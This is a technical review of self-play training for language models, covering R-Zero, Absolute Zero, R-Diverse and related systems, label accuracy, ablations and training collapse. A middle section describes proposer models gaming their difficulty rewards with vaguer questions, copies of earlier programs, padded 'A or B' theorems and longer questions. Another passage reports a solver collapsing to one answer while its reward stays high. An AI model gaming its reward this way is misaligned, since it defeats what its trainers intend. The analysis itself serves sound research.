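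Rejecting near-ties is only a partial remedy, because a wrong answer can still win by a wide margin. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) kept R-Zero's reward for the Challenger but required the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This rule would drop the round-table question, where the top two answers split 5 to 4. In a system that also kept a record of the Solver's past errors, the rule raised label accuracy from 72% to 75% on a shared set of questions and added 1.4 points to the average mathematics score.

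### How often the labels were right

Huang and colleagues used a stronger model to estimate how many pseudo-labels were correct. After each of the first three iterations, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 200 questions written for their 4B model, treated its answers as the truth, and counted how many pseudo-labels matched. In a later analysis, they used Google's Gemini as the judge, sampled 500 questions, and covered three model sizes and a fourth iteration.

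| Iteration | 4B, judged by GPT-4o | 4B, judged by Gemini | 1.7B, judged by Gemini | 0.6B, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 45.2% | 44.0% |

Label accuracy falls in every column. By the fourth iteration, more than half of the labels were wrong when checked against Gemini, so the Solver was being rewarded for wrong answers on most of its questions. Model size made surprisingly little difference, because a stronger Solver's majority vote is more accurate on any given question, but its Challenger also learns to write harder questions.

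The exact level is much less certain than the direction. In the third iteration, the two judges' figures for the 4B model differ by 14 points, which is too much for the small samples alone to explain. The judges are language models and may also make more mistakes as the questions get harder, which would explain part of the measured fall. Ambiguous questions also have no single correct answer for either judge to find.

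Wei and colleagues later also found that label accuracy declined when they trained an 8B model by self-play with R-Zero's reward and the usual limits on agreement. A strong language model proposed reference answers for 200 of the generated questions, and people verified and corrected them. Label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. The labels were more accurate than in R-Zero's own tests, but the model was larger and the vote used 12 answers.

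Majority voting gave more accurate answers than single attempts on all three sets of questions, even as the labels became less accurate. On the third set, as judged by GPT-4o, the untrained model and the three trained Solvers scored between 44.0% and 50.5% with single answers, while the labels scored 63.0%. The labels' accuracy fell because the questions became harder faster than the Solver improved. The Solver from the first iteration, for example, scored 59.0% on the first set and 47.0% on the third.

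Huang and colleagues take the second and third Solvers' scores on the questions from their own iterations, 51.5% and 50.5%, as evidence that the Challenger was matching difficulty to the Solver's ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all four models, including the untrained one, scored between 51.5% and 53.5% on the second set. Those questions therefore do not seem to match the second Solver in particular. The second Solver also scored slightly lower on them than the first, though with 200 questions the difference may be chance.

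### What happened when training continued

The 4B model made most of its gain in the first iteration, when its average mathematics score rose from 42.58 to 48.06. The score reached 49.07 over the next two iterations, then fell to 46.52 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues found that every model size they tested eventually got worse, though larger models did so later. The 0.6B model performed best after just one iteration.

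They doubt that wrong labels are the whole explanation. Their main evidence is that the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model tolerated 48.8%. This comparison overstates the difference. The 0.6B model reached its best score in the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and declined in the second, when 53.4% were correct. The 4B model still improved slightly in its third iteration, with 48.8% correct. The gap is therefore about 5 points instead of 22, though it still doesn't suggest a fixed level of accuracy below which training fails.

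Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or exaggerate its existing biases. Their figures cannot separate these effects from those of bad labels, because the questions, labels and Solver all change in each iteration.

Scores can decline in later rounds and still remain above where they started. After its sharp drop, the 4B model was still almost 4 points above its untrained score. Wei and colleagues found a more gradual decline when they ran seven rounds of self-play on an 8B model, using their rule against near-ties but giving no guidance about which weaknesses to practise. Its mathematics average rose from 63.4% before training to a peak of 69.5% in the third round, then slipped to 68.0% by the seventh. The two experiments use different models, filters and sets of benchmarks, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the second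 decline gentler. Both suggest that extra rounds use a great deal of computation for little or no gain.

### What each component contributes

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero's parts by removing them one at a time from the 4B system. The full system's mathematics score in this comparison was measured after one iteration. The general average covers three benchmarks of questions from many subjects.

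| Version | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 42.58 | 26.34 |
| Full R-Zero | 48.06 | 30.41 |
| Challenger not trained | 44.36 | 26.32 |
| No repetition penalty | 45.76 | 27.56 |
| No filter on agreement | 47.35 | 24.26 |

Training the Challenger matters most for mathematics. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the Solver gains only 1.8 points over the base model, about a third of the full gain. Penalizing repeated questions adds another 2.3 points, which suggests that variety matters as well as difficulty.

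The filter's effect is harder to explain. Removing it lowers the mathematics score by only 0.7 points but the general benchmark score by more than 6, leaving the model below its untrained score on the general benchmarks. If the filter helped mainly by removing wrong labels, the drop should probably be larger in mathematics, the subject of the training questions. The experiment also removes both of the filter's limits at once, so it does not show whether the harm comes from the very easy questions or from those on which the Solver's answers are scattered.

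The general average also varies between comparisons in the paper, from 26.32 in one to 28.52 in another, for what appears to be the same setup with an untrained Challenger. Differences of a couple of points on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence, though the filter's effect is larger than that.

Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does.

| Iteration | Two models: mathematics | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics | One model: correct labels |
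|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The single model peaked after one iteration, and by the third about two-thirds of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it has learned to write. This is plausible, but the two versions also produced different questions, so the single model may have written harder or less clear ones. Using one model to both write and answer questions is less risky in Absolute Zero, where the labels do not come from the model.

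When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's restriction to mathematics from the Challenger's instructions, the model also wrote questions about logic and common sense. The 8B model's averages in mathematics and general reasoning both rose by about half a point, and the 4B model's scores barely changed. Voting can evidently work outside mathematics when answers are short enough to compare, but gains this small do not show that the broader questions are better.

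### Starting from a topic and adding tests

Self-questioning language models, introduced in 2025, are a close variant of R-Zero. Given a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems, a proposer writes questions and a solver answers them, much as in R-Zero. The proposer earns a reward for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver's reward depends on a majority vote. For programming, the proposer writes test cases along with each problem, and the solver's program has to pass them.

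The prompts set restrictions as well as a topic. The algebra prompt asks for linear equations with no more than two variables, whole-number coefficients and a unique solution. These restrictions probably make voting more reliable, because a question with one exact answer leaves less room for disagreement about what it means. The prompt also tells the model to write three problems and select the last, to encourage variety.

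A printed arithmetic example shows how a majority vote could go wrong. After 20 training steps, the proposer generates the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculates the division as about 3.69, rounds it down to 3, and answers 235. The correct value is about 235.69. The question has no instruction to round down, but if most of the solver's samples did so, 235 would become the label. The published settings use four samples per question, so two matching answers can be enough to win.

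Test cases provide a weaker check here than Absolute Zero's use of the interpreter, because the proposer writes both the inputs and the expected outputs itself, with no program to produce them. The computer can determine exactly whether the solver's program gives those outputs, but the outputs may be wrong. If the proposer miscounts when it writes a test, a correct program will be penalised. The test cases are still useful because the solver's code has to run and match several stated results.

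The gains were substantial on narrow tests. With the proposer updated every five steps, a 3B model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A related 3B coding model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. These models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they were not base models. The improved scores are the best test results from any point in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. Using the test to choose the best point somewhat inflates the gains.

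Training the proposer mattered less here than in R-Zero. With a fixed proposer, scores still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations, probably because the topic prompt already steered the questions toward the right kind of problem and left the proposer less to learn. On programming, the score with a fixed proposer was 34.3%, a gain less than half that of the full method, though programming results varied more between runs.

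The designers also compared the majority-vote reward with one that only checked whether the answer was in the right format. The majority-vote reward did significantly better, so the improvement did not come only from learning where to put the answer. They acknowledge that, as in R-Zero, the vote cannot correct the solver if it keeps settling on one wrong answer. They suggest mixing in some questions with known answers, which would bring back some of the human data that the method was meant to avoid.

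## How the task proposer is rewarded, and how it exploits the reward

The best practice task is the one that would teach the solver the most, but nobody can measure that in advance. Absolute Zero and R-Zero estimate it from a few of the solver's answers, and reward the proposer for tasks that seem neither too easy nor too hard. The proposer can learn to score well on this estimate with tasks that teach the solver very little. Several research groups have found proposers doing this, even in a system where a computer checks every answer.

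### How each system measures difficulty

In Absolute Zero, the solver attempts each proposed task eight times. If s is the share of correct answers, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

R-Zero's reward depends on p, the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common answer:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The table compares the two formulas for eight answers, although R-Zero collects ten.

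| Number out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward for that many correct answers | R-Zero's reward for that many matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a task the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. A task the solver gets right half the time earns 0.5.

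However, the proposer cannot count on getting exactly one success. If the solver's true chance of success on a task is q, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸. The second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail and the proposer earns nothing. The average is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 26%, and falls to 0.53 at 12.5% and 0.07 at 1%. Absolute Zero's proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which is harder than R-Zero's target. With 100 attempts per task instead of eight, the best success rate would be below 5%.

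Because R-Zero's formula measures agreement instead of correctness, its Challenger can raise its reward by making an easy question vaguer. Suppose all eight answers agree on the price of a train ticket. If the Challenger rewords the question so that it is unclear whether the price includes a booking fee, and the answers split four to four, the reward rises from 0 to 1 even though the mathematics is no harder.

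Other systems use the same idea with a different curve. One is SPICE, which writes questions about documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives SPICE's reward as exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v is the variance of the solver's results. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the reward is 1 for four correct answers out of eight, 0.99 for three and 0.82 for two. The rounded peak seems sensible because eight answers give only a rough measure of the solver's success rate. A solver with a 50% chance of success gets exactly four out of eight right only about 27% of the time.

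### Rewarding variety

A proposer that has found one suitable question could earn a high reward by writing it repeatedly. To discourage this, R-Zero groups similar questions in each batch into clusters and reduces each question's reward by its cluster's share of the batch. It measures similarity with BLEU, which is based on how many short word sequences two texts share. In a batch of 100, each question in a cluster of 20 would lose 0.2, while a question unlike all the others would lose 0.01.

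At these rates, a repetitive question can still earn more than a new one. If one of those 20 similar questions splits the Solver's answers evenly, it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A completely new question on which six of eight answers agree earns 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. The penalty also has no effect when all the questions in a batch belong to one cluster, because it is the same for each question and GRPO cancels it when subtracting the group's average reward.

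Absolute Zero has no such penalty and relies instead on the past tasks in the proposer's prompt. Removing these examples lowered the 7B system's overall score from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than leaving the proposer role untrained, which lowered it to 45.4. The untrained proposer still changed, because it shares its parameters with the solver, which continued to learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the proposer may help so little because learning one role interferes with learning the other.

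Zhao and colleagues also tried to reward variety directly. One version rewarded the proposer for programs that would take many edits to turn into the examples in its prompt. Another rewarded it for inputs and outputs that had rarely appeared before. Neither made a significant difference to performance. Edit distance may be a poor target because a proposer can increase it by renaming variables or adding lines that do nothing, but they do not report whether this happened.

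The group tested four ways of combining several rewards by adding and multiplying them, and simple addition gave the most stable training. But addition lets a proposer make up for a poor score on one measure with a good score on another, so a very unusual program could earn a reward even if the solver learned nothing from it.

### Tasks that meet the requirements and teach little

A small example of the problem arose during Absolute Zero's development. Zhao and colleagues wanted later programs to build on earlier ones so that tasks would become harder during training. In about half of the proposals for deduction and abduction, they required the model to use one to three earlier programs inside a new one, and they discarded any new program that omitted a required one.

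The model often met this requirement by calling an earlier program g and returning its result unchanged. The new program gives g(x) for every input x, so it is no harder than g. If g is still difficult for the solver, the copy can receive as much reward as g did. The requirement made no significant difference to performance, and the researchers dropped it. They suggested rejecting programs whose output equals g(x), but did not try this. A program that returned g(x) + 1 would pass such a check and be barely harder than g.

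Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a more serious case in formal mathematics. Their system aims to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, so it is not zero-data training. The theorems are in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, a proposer writes an easier, related one for practice.

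The difficulty reward resembles Absolute Zero's. The solver makes eight attempts at each practice theorem, and the proposer earns 1 minus the share that succeed. It earns nothing if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. In a long run with only this reward, the proposer drifted toward long, convoluted theorems. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B". Proving either part proves the whole statement, so the proposer can probably make a theorem harder by adding useless alternatives that the solver must search through to find a part it can prove. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, so it does not filter out theorems that aren't worth proving.

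Bailey and colleagues add a third copy of the starting model, called the Guide, which scores each practice theorem for its relevance to the target and the simplicity of its statement. The system multiplies this score by the difficulty reward, so a theorem of ideal difficulty earns nothing if the Guide gives it a zero. With the Guide, "A or B" conclusions stayed about as common as among the target theorems. In one example, the target needed a separate argument for each possible order of a triangle's sides. The proposer wrote a practice theorem that assumed one particular order, which is a natural first step. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

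The full system also solved more of the targets. Extrapolating from curves fitted to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that its eventual solve rate would be 7% higher than that of the best method that trained only on the targets. When they refitted the curves to random halves of the data, the estimated eventual solve rate changed by only 1.1%. After 200 rounds, their 7B model had solved more targets than a related 671B model solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had made eight attempts at every target in every round and learned from its successes.

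Bailey and colleagues read practice theorems from a long trial run, looked for flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores, so the Guide is good at catching faults that someone had already noticed. They also fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would give scores in the right format. Because the Guide does not change during training, a proposer could in principle learn to get high scores with a new kind of bad theorem. The Guide's scores stayed high throughout the run, but they would also have stayed high if the proposer had learned to do this. The steady share of "A or B" conclusions is better evidence, because it does not depend on the Guide's scores.

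### Longer questions instead of harder ones

When questions are written in ordinary language, a proposer can make them harder just by making them longer. Every extra condition gives the solver another chance to make a mistake, which lowers agreement among its answers. Extra text can also reduce a question's word overlap with others in the batch, which lowers the repetition penalty.

Yu and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran R-Zero with its public code. They measured variety by the number of different two-word sequences in the questions. Their variety score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then began to rise as the questions became far longer. Longer texts contain more different word pairs whatever they are about, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the rise mostly reflected length.

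The questions did become harder during training. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write reference answers and counted how often an 8B base model got the questions wrong, and the error rate rose. They attribute the rise mainly to the questions' extra length rather than to deeper reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not compare long and short questions that require the same reasoning, so the rise may have had other causes as well.

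Their own system, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes each question. With these examples, the questions stayed stable in length and variety while still getting harder. The 8B model averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 under R-Zero. The solver also trained on the human examples, so the gain cannot be attributed to better self-written questions alone.

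### Old problems in new words

A penalty based on shared words treats two questions as different if their wording differs enough, even when the maths is the same. In an invented example, a farm has 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs between them, and the solver must find the number of rabbits. In a second question, a car park holds 20 cars and motorcycles with 56 wheels between them, and the solver must find the number of cars. Both questions reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56, and both have the answer 8.

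Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, call this the "diversity illusion" and identify two gaps in R-Zero's repetition penalty. The penalty compares the wording of questions instead of the reasoning they require, and only within one batch, so the Challenger can repeat an old problem in a later batch without penalty. In their R-Zero runs, the penalty fell while repetition rose, both within each iteration and from one iteration to the next.

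Some of the evidence comes from GPT-4o, which was not part of the system. It compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier iterations and judged whether it was equivalent to any of them. For R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% by the end.

R-Diverse addresses both gaps. To compare reasoning, a separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with general names such as x and y in place of chickens or cars. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar embeddings. The two questions above should have embeddings that are very close together. To prevent repetition over time, the system stores the embeddings of past questions and penalises a new question if it is close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. The Solver also practises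 on some of the stored questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so that it does not forget earlier skills.

Li and colleagues define the difficulty reward as the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is exactly half of R-Zero's. Halving the reward would make no difference by itself, because GRPO rescales rewards. But a repetition penalty of the same size then has twice the weight relative to difficulty.

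| Mathematics average | R-Zero, 4B | R-Diverse, 4B | R-Zero, 8B | R-Diverse, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.58 | 42.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| After 3 iterations | 49.07 | 50.68 | 54.69 | 55.40 |
| After 5 iterations | 42.9 | 52.59 | 53.1 | 56.46 |

The advantage is modest after three iterations and, for the 4B model, very large after five. Most of that later difference comes from R-Zero's decline almost to its starting score. Over R-Zero's best score, the advantage is about 3.5 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B model.

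Both remedies seem to help. The 4B model scored 49.88 without the penalties for resembling stored questions and 50.50 without the comparison by reasoning. The questions also remained suitably difficult as they became more varied. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, each Solver got between 47% and 51% of the next iteration's questions right.

GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions in the last iteration to be repeats, down from 59%. The method also uses two outside models, one to write the programs and one to compare them, and works only for questions that a short program can represent.

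### A proposer that stops adapting

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's proposer could get stuck after one iteration. In their five-iteration runs, average agreement among the solver's answers rose between the first and second iterations from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8B model. R-Zero's filter discards questions with agreement above 0.7, so most of the new questions were too easy to keep.

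The problem was visible in the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, and in a measure of how much learnable structure the questions hold. Both stopped changing after the second iteration, although the solver was still training. Two standard measures of diversity did not reveal the problem. The word overlap among questions and the share of questions whose meaning was far from that of every earlier question both stayed flat from start to finish.

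Dineen and colleagues suggest that the proposer settles on a few templates that reliably cause errors or disagreement. Their own numbers do not fit this well. A question with 0.9 agreement earns only 0.2 under R-Zero's formula, and nothing under the version they describe, which rewards only agreement between 0.3 and 0.7. A proposer that had found a way to exploit the reward should have kept agreement near one half. It seems more likely that this proposer's questions had become too fixed to adapt as the solver improved.

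Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, limits which tokens (words or pieces of words) the proposer can use. For every batch, the system randomly picks 15% or 25% of the proposer's fixed list of tokens and sets their probability to zero. It never blocks the tokens needed for the required format. The blocked set changes with each batch, so the proposer cannot rely on one phrase or on a fixed substitute for it.

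| Share of tokens available | 4B model, average score | 8B model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| 100% (no dropout) | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 85% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 75% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The 8B model gained 4.4 points over the run without dropout, but the 4B model gained only 1 point with the milder setting and lost almost 2 with the stronger one. Dineen and colleagues think a larger model has more ways to express the same idea, so it is less affected when words are missing. The 8B gain is also large partly because ordinary training had raised the score by only 0.5 points. The AMC, a set of school competition problems, accounts for 1.8 of the 4.4 points, and scores on it varied a lot between runs.

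Randomly blocking words might increase variety only by producing nonsense, so Dineen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check the questions from the last iteration. With dropout, the 8B proposer generated 1,408 questions in the useful range of difficulty, and GPT-4.1 mini classified 1,112 of them as properly posed. Without dropout, it generated 510, of which 465 were classified as properly posed. The Vendi score was higher with dropout even among the properly posed questions. But most of the proposer's stated answers were wrong both with and without dropout, which matters because the group trained the solver on those answers instead of on the majority answer.

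A further experiment tested the quality of the questions separately from the effect of wrong answers. The group kept only problems where GPT-5 mini independently reached the stated answer, and used them to train a new 4B model. The model averaged 41.3 across seven tests when trained on problems written with dropout, and 38.2 when trained on problems written without it. This supports the claim that dropout improves the questions themselves, though most of the difference came from two of the tests.

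Simpler ways of adding randomness worked less well. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely words more probable, but at 1.5 or above the proposer could not fill a batch with valid questions. The 8B model scored 41.6 and 41.5 with two existing methods that keep a model from becoming too predictable during training. Both methods left the length and content of the questions almost unchanged.

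### Whether the proposer needs training

All these remedies are meant to repair a reward that the proposer has learned to exploit or no longer responds to. It would be simpler to leave the proposer untrained and choose carefully among its questions. Four systems have been tested with an untrained proposer, and the last column of the table gives the share of the full system's gain that remained.

| System and test | Before training | Proposer untrained | Full system | Gain that remained |
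|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7B, code and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| R-Zero, 4B, mathematics | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 32% |
| R-Few, 8B, mathematics | 63.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 61% |
| Self-questioning, 3B, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 91% |
| Self-questioning, 3B, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 77% |
| Self-questioning, 3B, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 | 32% |

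Training the proposer helped in every case, but the size of the benefit varied widely. It usually mattered less where the proposer had other guidance, such as past tasks in Absolute Zero, human examples in R-Few, or a narrow topic in self-questioning. R-Zero's Challenger works from one general prompt, and most of the gain disappeared when it wasn't trained. The programming result does not fit this pattern, and the systems differ in too many other ways for the table to show the cause. The R-Few figures are also somewhat doubtful, because Yu and colleagues report smaller losses in their text than in their table. For mathematics, the text gives 1.9 points and the table gives 3.0, and the smaller figure matches a different row.

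Training length probably matters too. Bailey and colleagues found that a proposer with fixed parameters held the solver back in long runs, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. Absolute Zero's untrained proposer partly avoids this problem because it still changes along with the solver.

Careful selection, such as R-Zero's filter on agreement, can replace some of what training the proposer provides, but it can take a lot of computation. In the 8B run without dropout, Dineen and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the questions passed the filter. The solver answered each candidate question ten times, so it wrote about 157 answers for every question kept. Dropout reduced that to about 57. A good proposer is therefore valuable partly because it wastes less computation, and an untrained one could make up for some of its weakness by writing more questions.

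Selecting which questions enter training can also promote variety, without restricting how the proposer writes. Dineen and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Mishra that groups questions by meaning and favours a selection that covers many groups. In their own experiments with an 8B proposer, more than half of the benefit of dropout, which blocks words, required no change to the proposer's training. The average was 39.4 without dropout, 42.2 when they used it only while the proposer was writing the solver's questions, and 43.8 when they used it throughout.

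A difficulty reward, like selection by difficulty, also takes no account of what the solver needs to learn. A solver that is weak in geometry could keep receiving number theory questions at exactly the right level. Some methods diagnose weak skills and direct practice toward them. Wei and colleagues' system does this by keeping a record of the Solver's past errors. Bailey and colleagues do something similar by asking for practice theorems related to each unproved target. Their diagnosis is reliable because Lean checks the proofs, but the list of targets comes from outside. A record based on majority votes needs no such list, but it would miss the solver's most consistent mistakes, since those become the majority answer.

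Disagreement among several solvers could reveal some of those mistakes. Suppose one solver always answers 24 to the question about seating four people at a round table, and another always answers 6. Each is consistent with itself, so R-Zero's formula would give the question a reward of 0 with either solver. Comparing them shows that at least one is wrong or that the question has two readings. Rewarding the proposer for such disagreement would encourage questions that expose confident errors, which R-Zero does not reward. It would also still encourage ambiguous questions, and it would miss mistakes the solvers share, which may be many if they were trained from one base model. Disagreement would not show which answer was right, so the training label would still have to come from another source.

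In short runs, these alternatives weaken the case for training the proposer, especially when it already has examples or a clear topic to work from. The case is stronger in long runs, where a fixed set of questions becomes too easy for the solver. The ablations in the table do not compare trained and untrained proposers with equal computation, because computing the reward used in training requires many solver answers. A fairer test would let the untrained proposer use that computation to write and filter more questions.

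## Why training collapses, and the filter that prevents it

R-Zero's scores slipped by a few points in later iterations, but in the worst cases of self-training, a model's accuracy falls almost to zero while its reward stays close to the maximum. The clearest examples involve self-consistency rewards, which favour answers that match the model's other answers to the same question. Researchers first studied these failures on fixed sets of human-written questions, where the mechanism is easier to see because there is no proposer.

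### How agreement replaces correctness

Suppose a solver answers a question 16 times, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it. If nine answers are 24 and seven are 6, each 24 earns 9/16 and each 6 earns 7/16. The difference is small, but GRPO's rescaling gives each 24 an advantage of +0.88 and each 6 an advantage of −1.13. An answer key that listed 24 as correct would produce the same advantages. Repeated updates therefore make 24 more common whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 answers are 24, each earns a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the model.

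He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a version of this for majority voting. Let p be the solver's chance of giving the majority answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The model that best satisfies the reward and the penalty together gives the majority answer with probability

p_new = p · e^(1/β) ÷ (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

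Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% in three steps. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, p approaches 1. He et al. call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had.

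Sharpening alone need not do much harm. A model that always gave its original majority answers would be as accurate as a majority vote by the untrained model, which is often better than a single attempt. Accuracy can fall almost to zero only if the majority answers change. They can change because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can also make it more likely on others. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward without solving any of them.

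### What happened on fixed sets of questions

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this outcome in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by treating the most common of its 32 answers to each question as correct. When the training questions came from DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems taken mostly from a competition training site, accuracy on three separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with the true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, whereas with the true answers it kept rising gradually.

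The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, it gave the answer 1 to every question, along with a few unrelated words. Before training, it had reasoned step by step through a question about perfect squares below 2023. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on an easier set of questions.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained a 1.7B base model with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

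The rewards failed in different ways. The decline was gradual with majority voting. A reward for the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty per word led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

The starting model had a large effect on how long training lasted. Under settings chosen to speed up the process, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. A likely reason is that their most common answers were correct more often, so the vote stayed reliable for longer. But the seven models come from only three families, so other differences between the families could explain part of the pattern.

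### Why a stream of new questions is riskier

He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it collapsed, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When they repeated the smaller runs three times, training was stable every time with 32 problems and collapsed every time with 512.

They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After the first 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet scores on two separate mathematics tests improved. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. Since scores rose even with wrong labels, an early rise in test scores is poor evidence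 that the training labels are correct.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a run on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, in which accuracy stayed high. The model's samples soon agreed on nearly every problem, which left it little to learn from. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, so the pressure to agree continues. A proposer makes this pressure much stronger, because it can write new questions indefinitely and is rewarded for those that split the solver's answers.

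Whether training collapses also depends on how difficult the questions are. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model for three passes on the third of DAPO where its answers agreed most, and it did not collapse. On the easiest third, chosen instead by how often the model was right, the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, leaving little disagreement to remove. R-Zero's filter rejects questions on which the model's answers agree this much.

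Another remedy was to compute the labels once, with the untrained model, and never update them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with a continuously updated vote. R-Zero is between the two, since it updates its labels once per iteration. This may be one reason its decline was much milder than the collapse on DAPO.

### Turning the data gate off

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) brought back the proposer to test whether stability depends mainly on how a system rewards answers or on which tasks it lets into training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on Python tasks like Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output.

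Under the grounded reward, the solver had to match the program's real output. Under the self-consistency reward, each answer earned the share of 16 answers that agreed with it. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly on its tasks. The solver's answers were checked against the program's real output for the proposer's grounded reward, and against the output the proposer had claimed for its ungrounded reward. The gate admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and returned the same output twice, similar to Absolute Zero's validity checks, while turning the gate off admitted every proposal in a readable format.

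The group repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operations on whole numbers, such as ADD, MAX and ABS. The model had not seen this language in pretraining. Each valid expression has exactly one value, which is a whole number.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | untrained model | untrained model | 0.14 | 0.53 |
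| On | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | ungrounded | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | ungrounded | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | grounded | self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | ungrounded | self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solvers learned when the gate was on, and those rewarded only for agreement did almost as well as the one rewarded for matching the real outputs. Without the gate, every version lost nearly all of its original ability and also did worse on separate tests of finding inputs and writing code.

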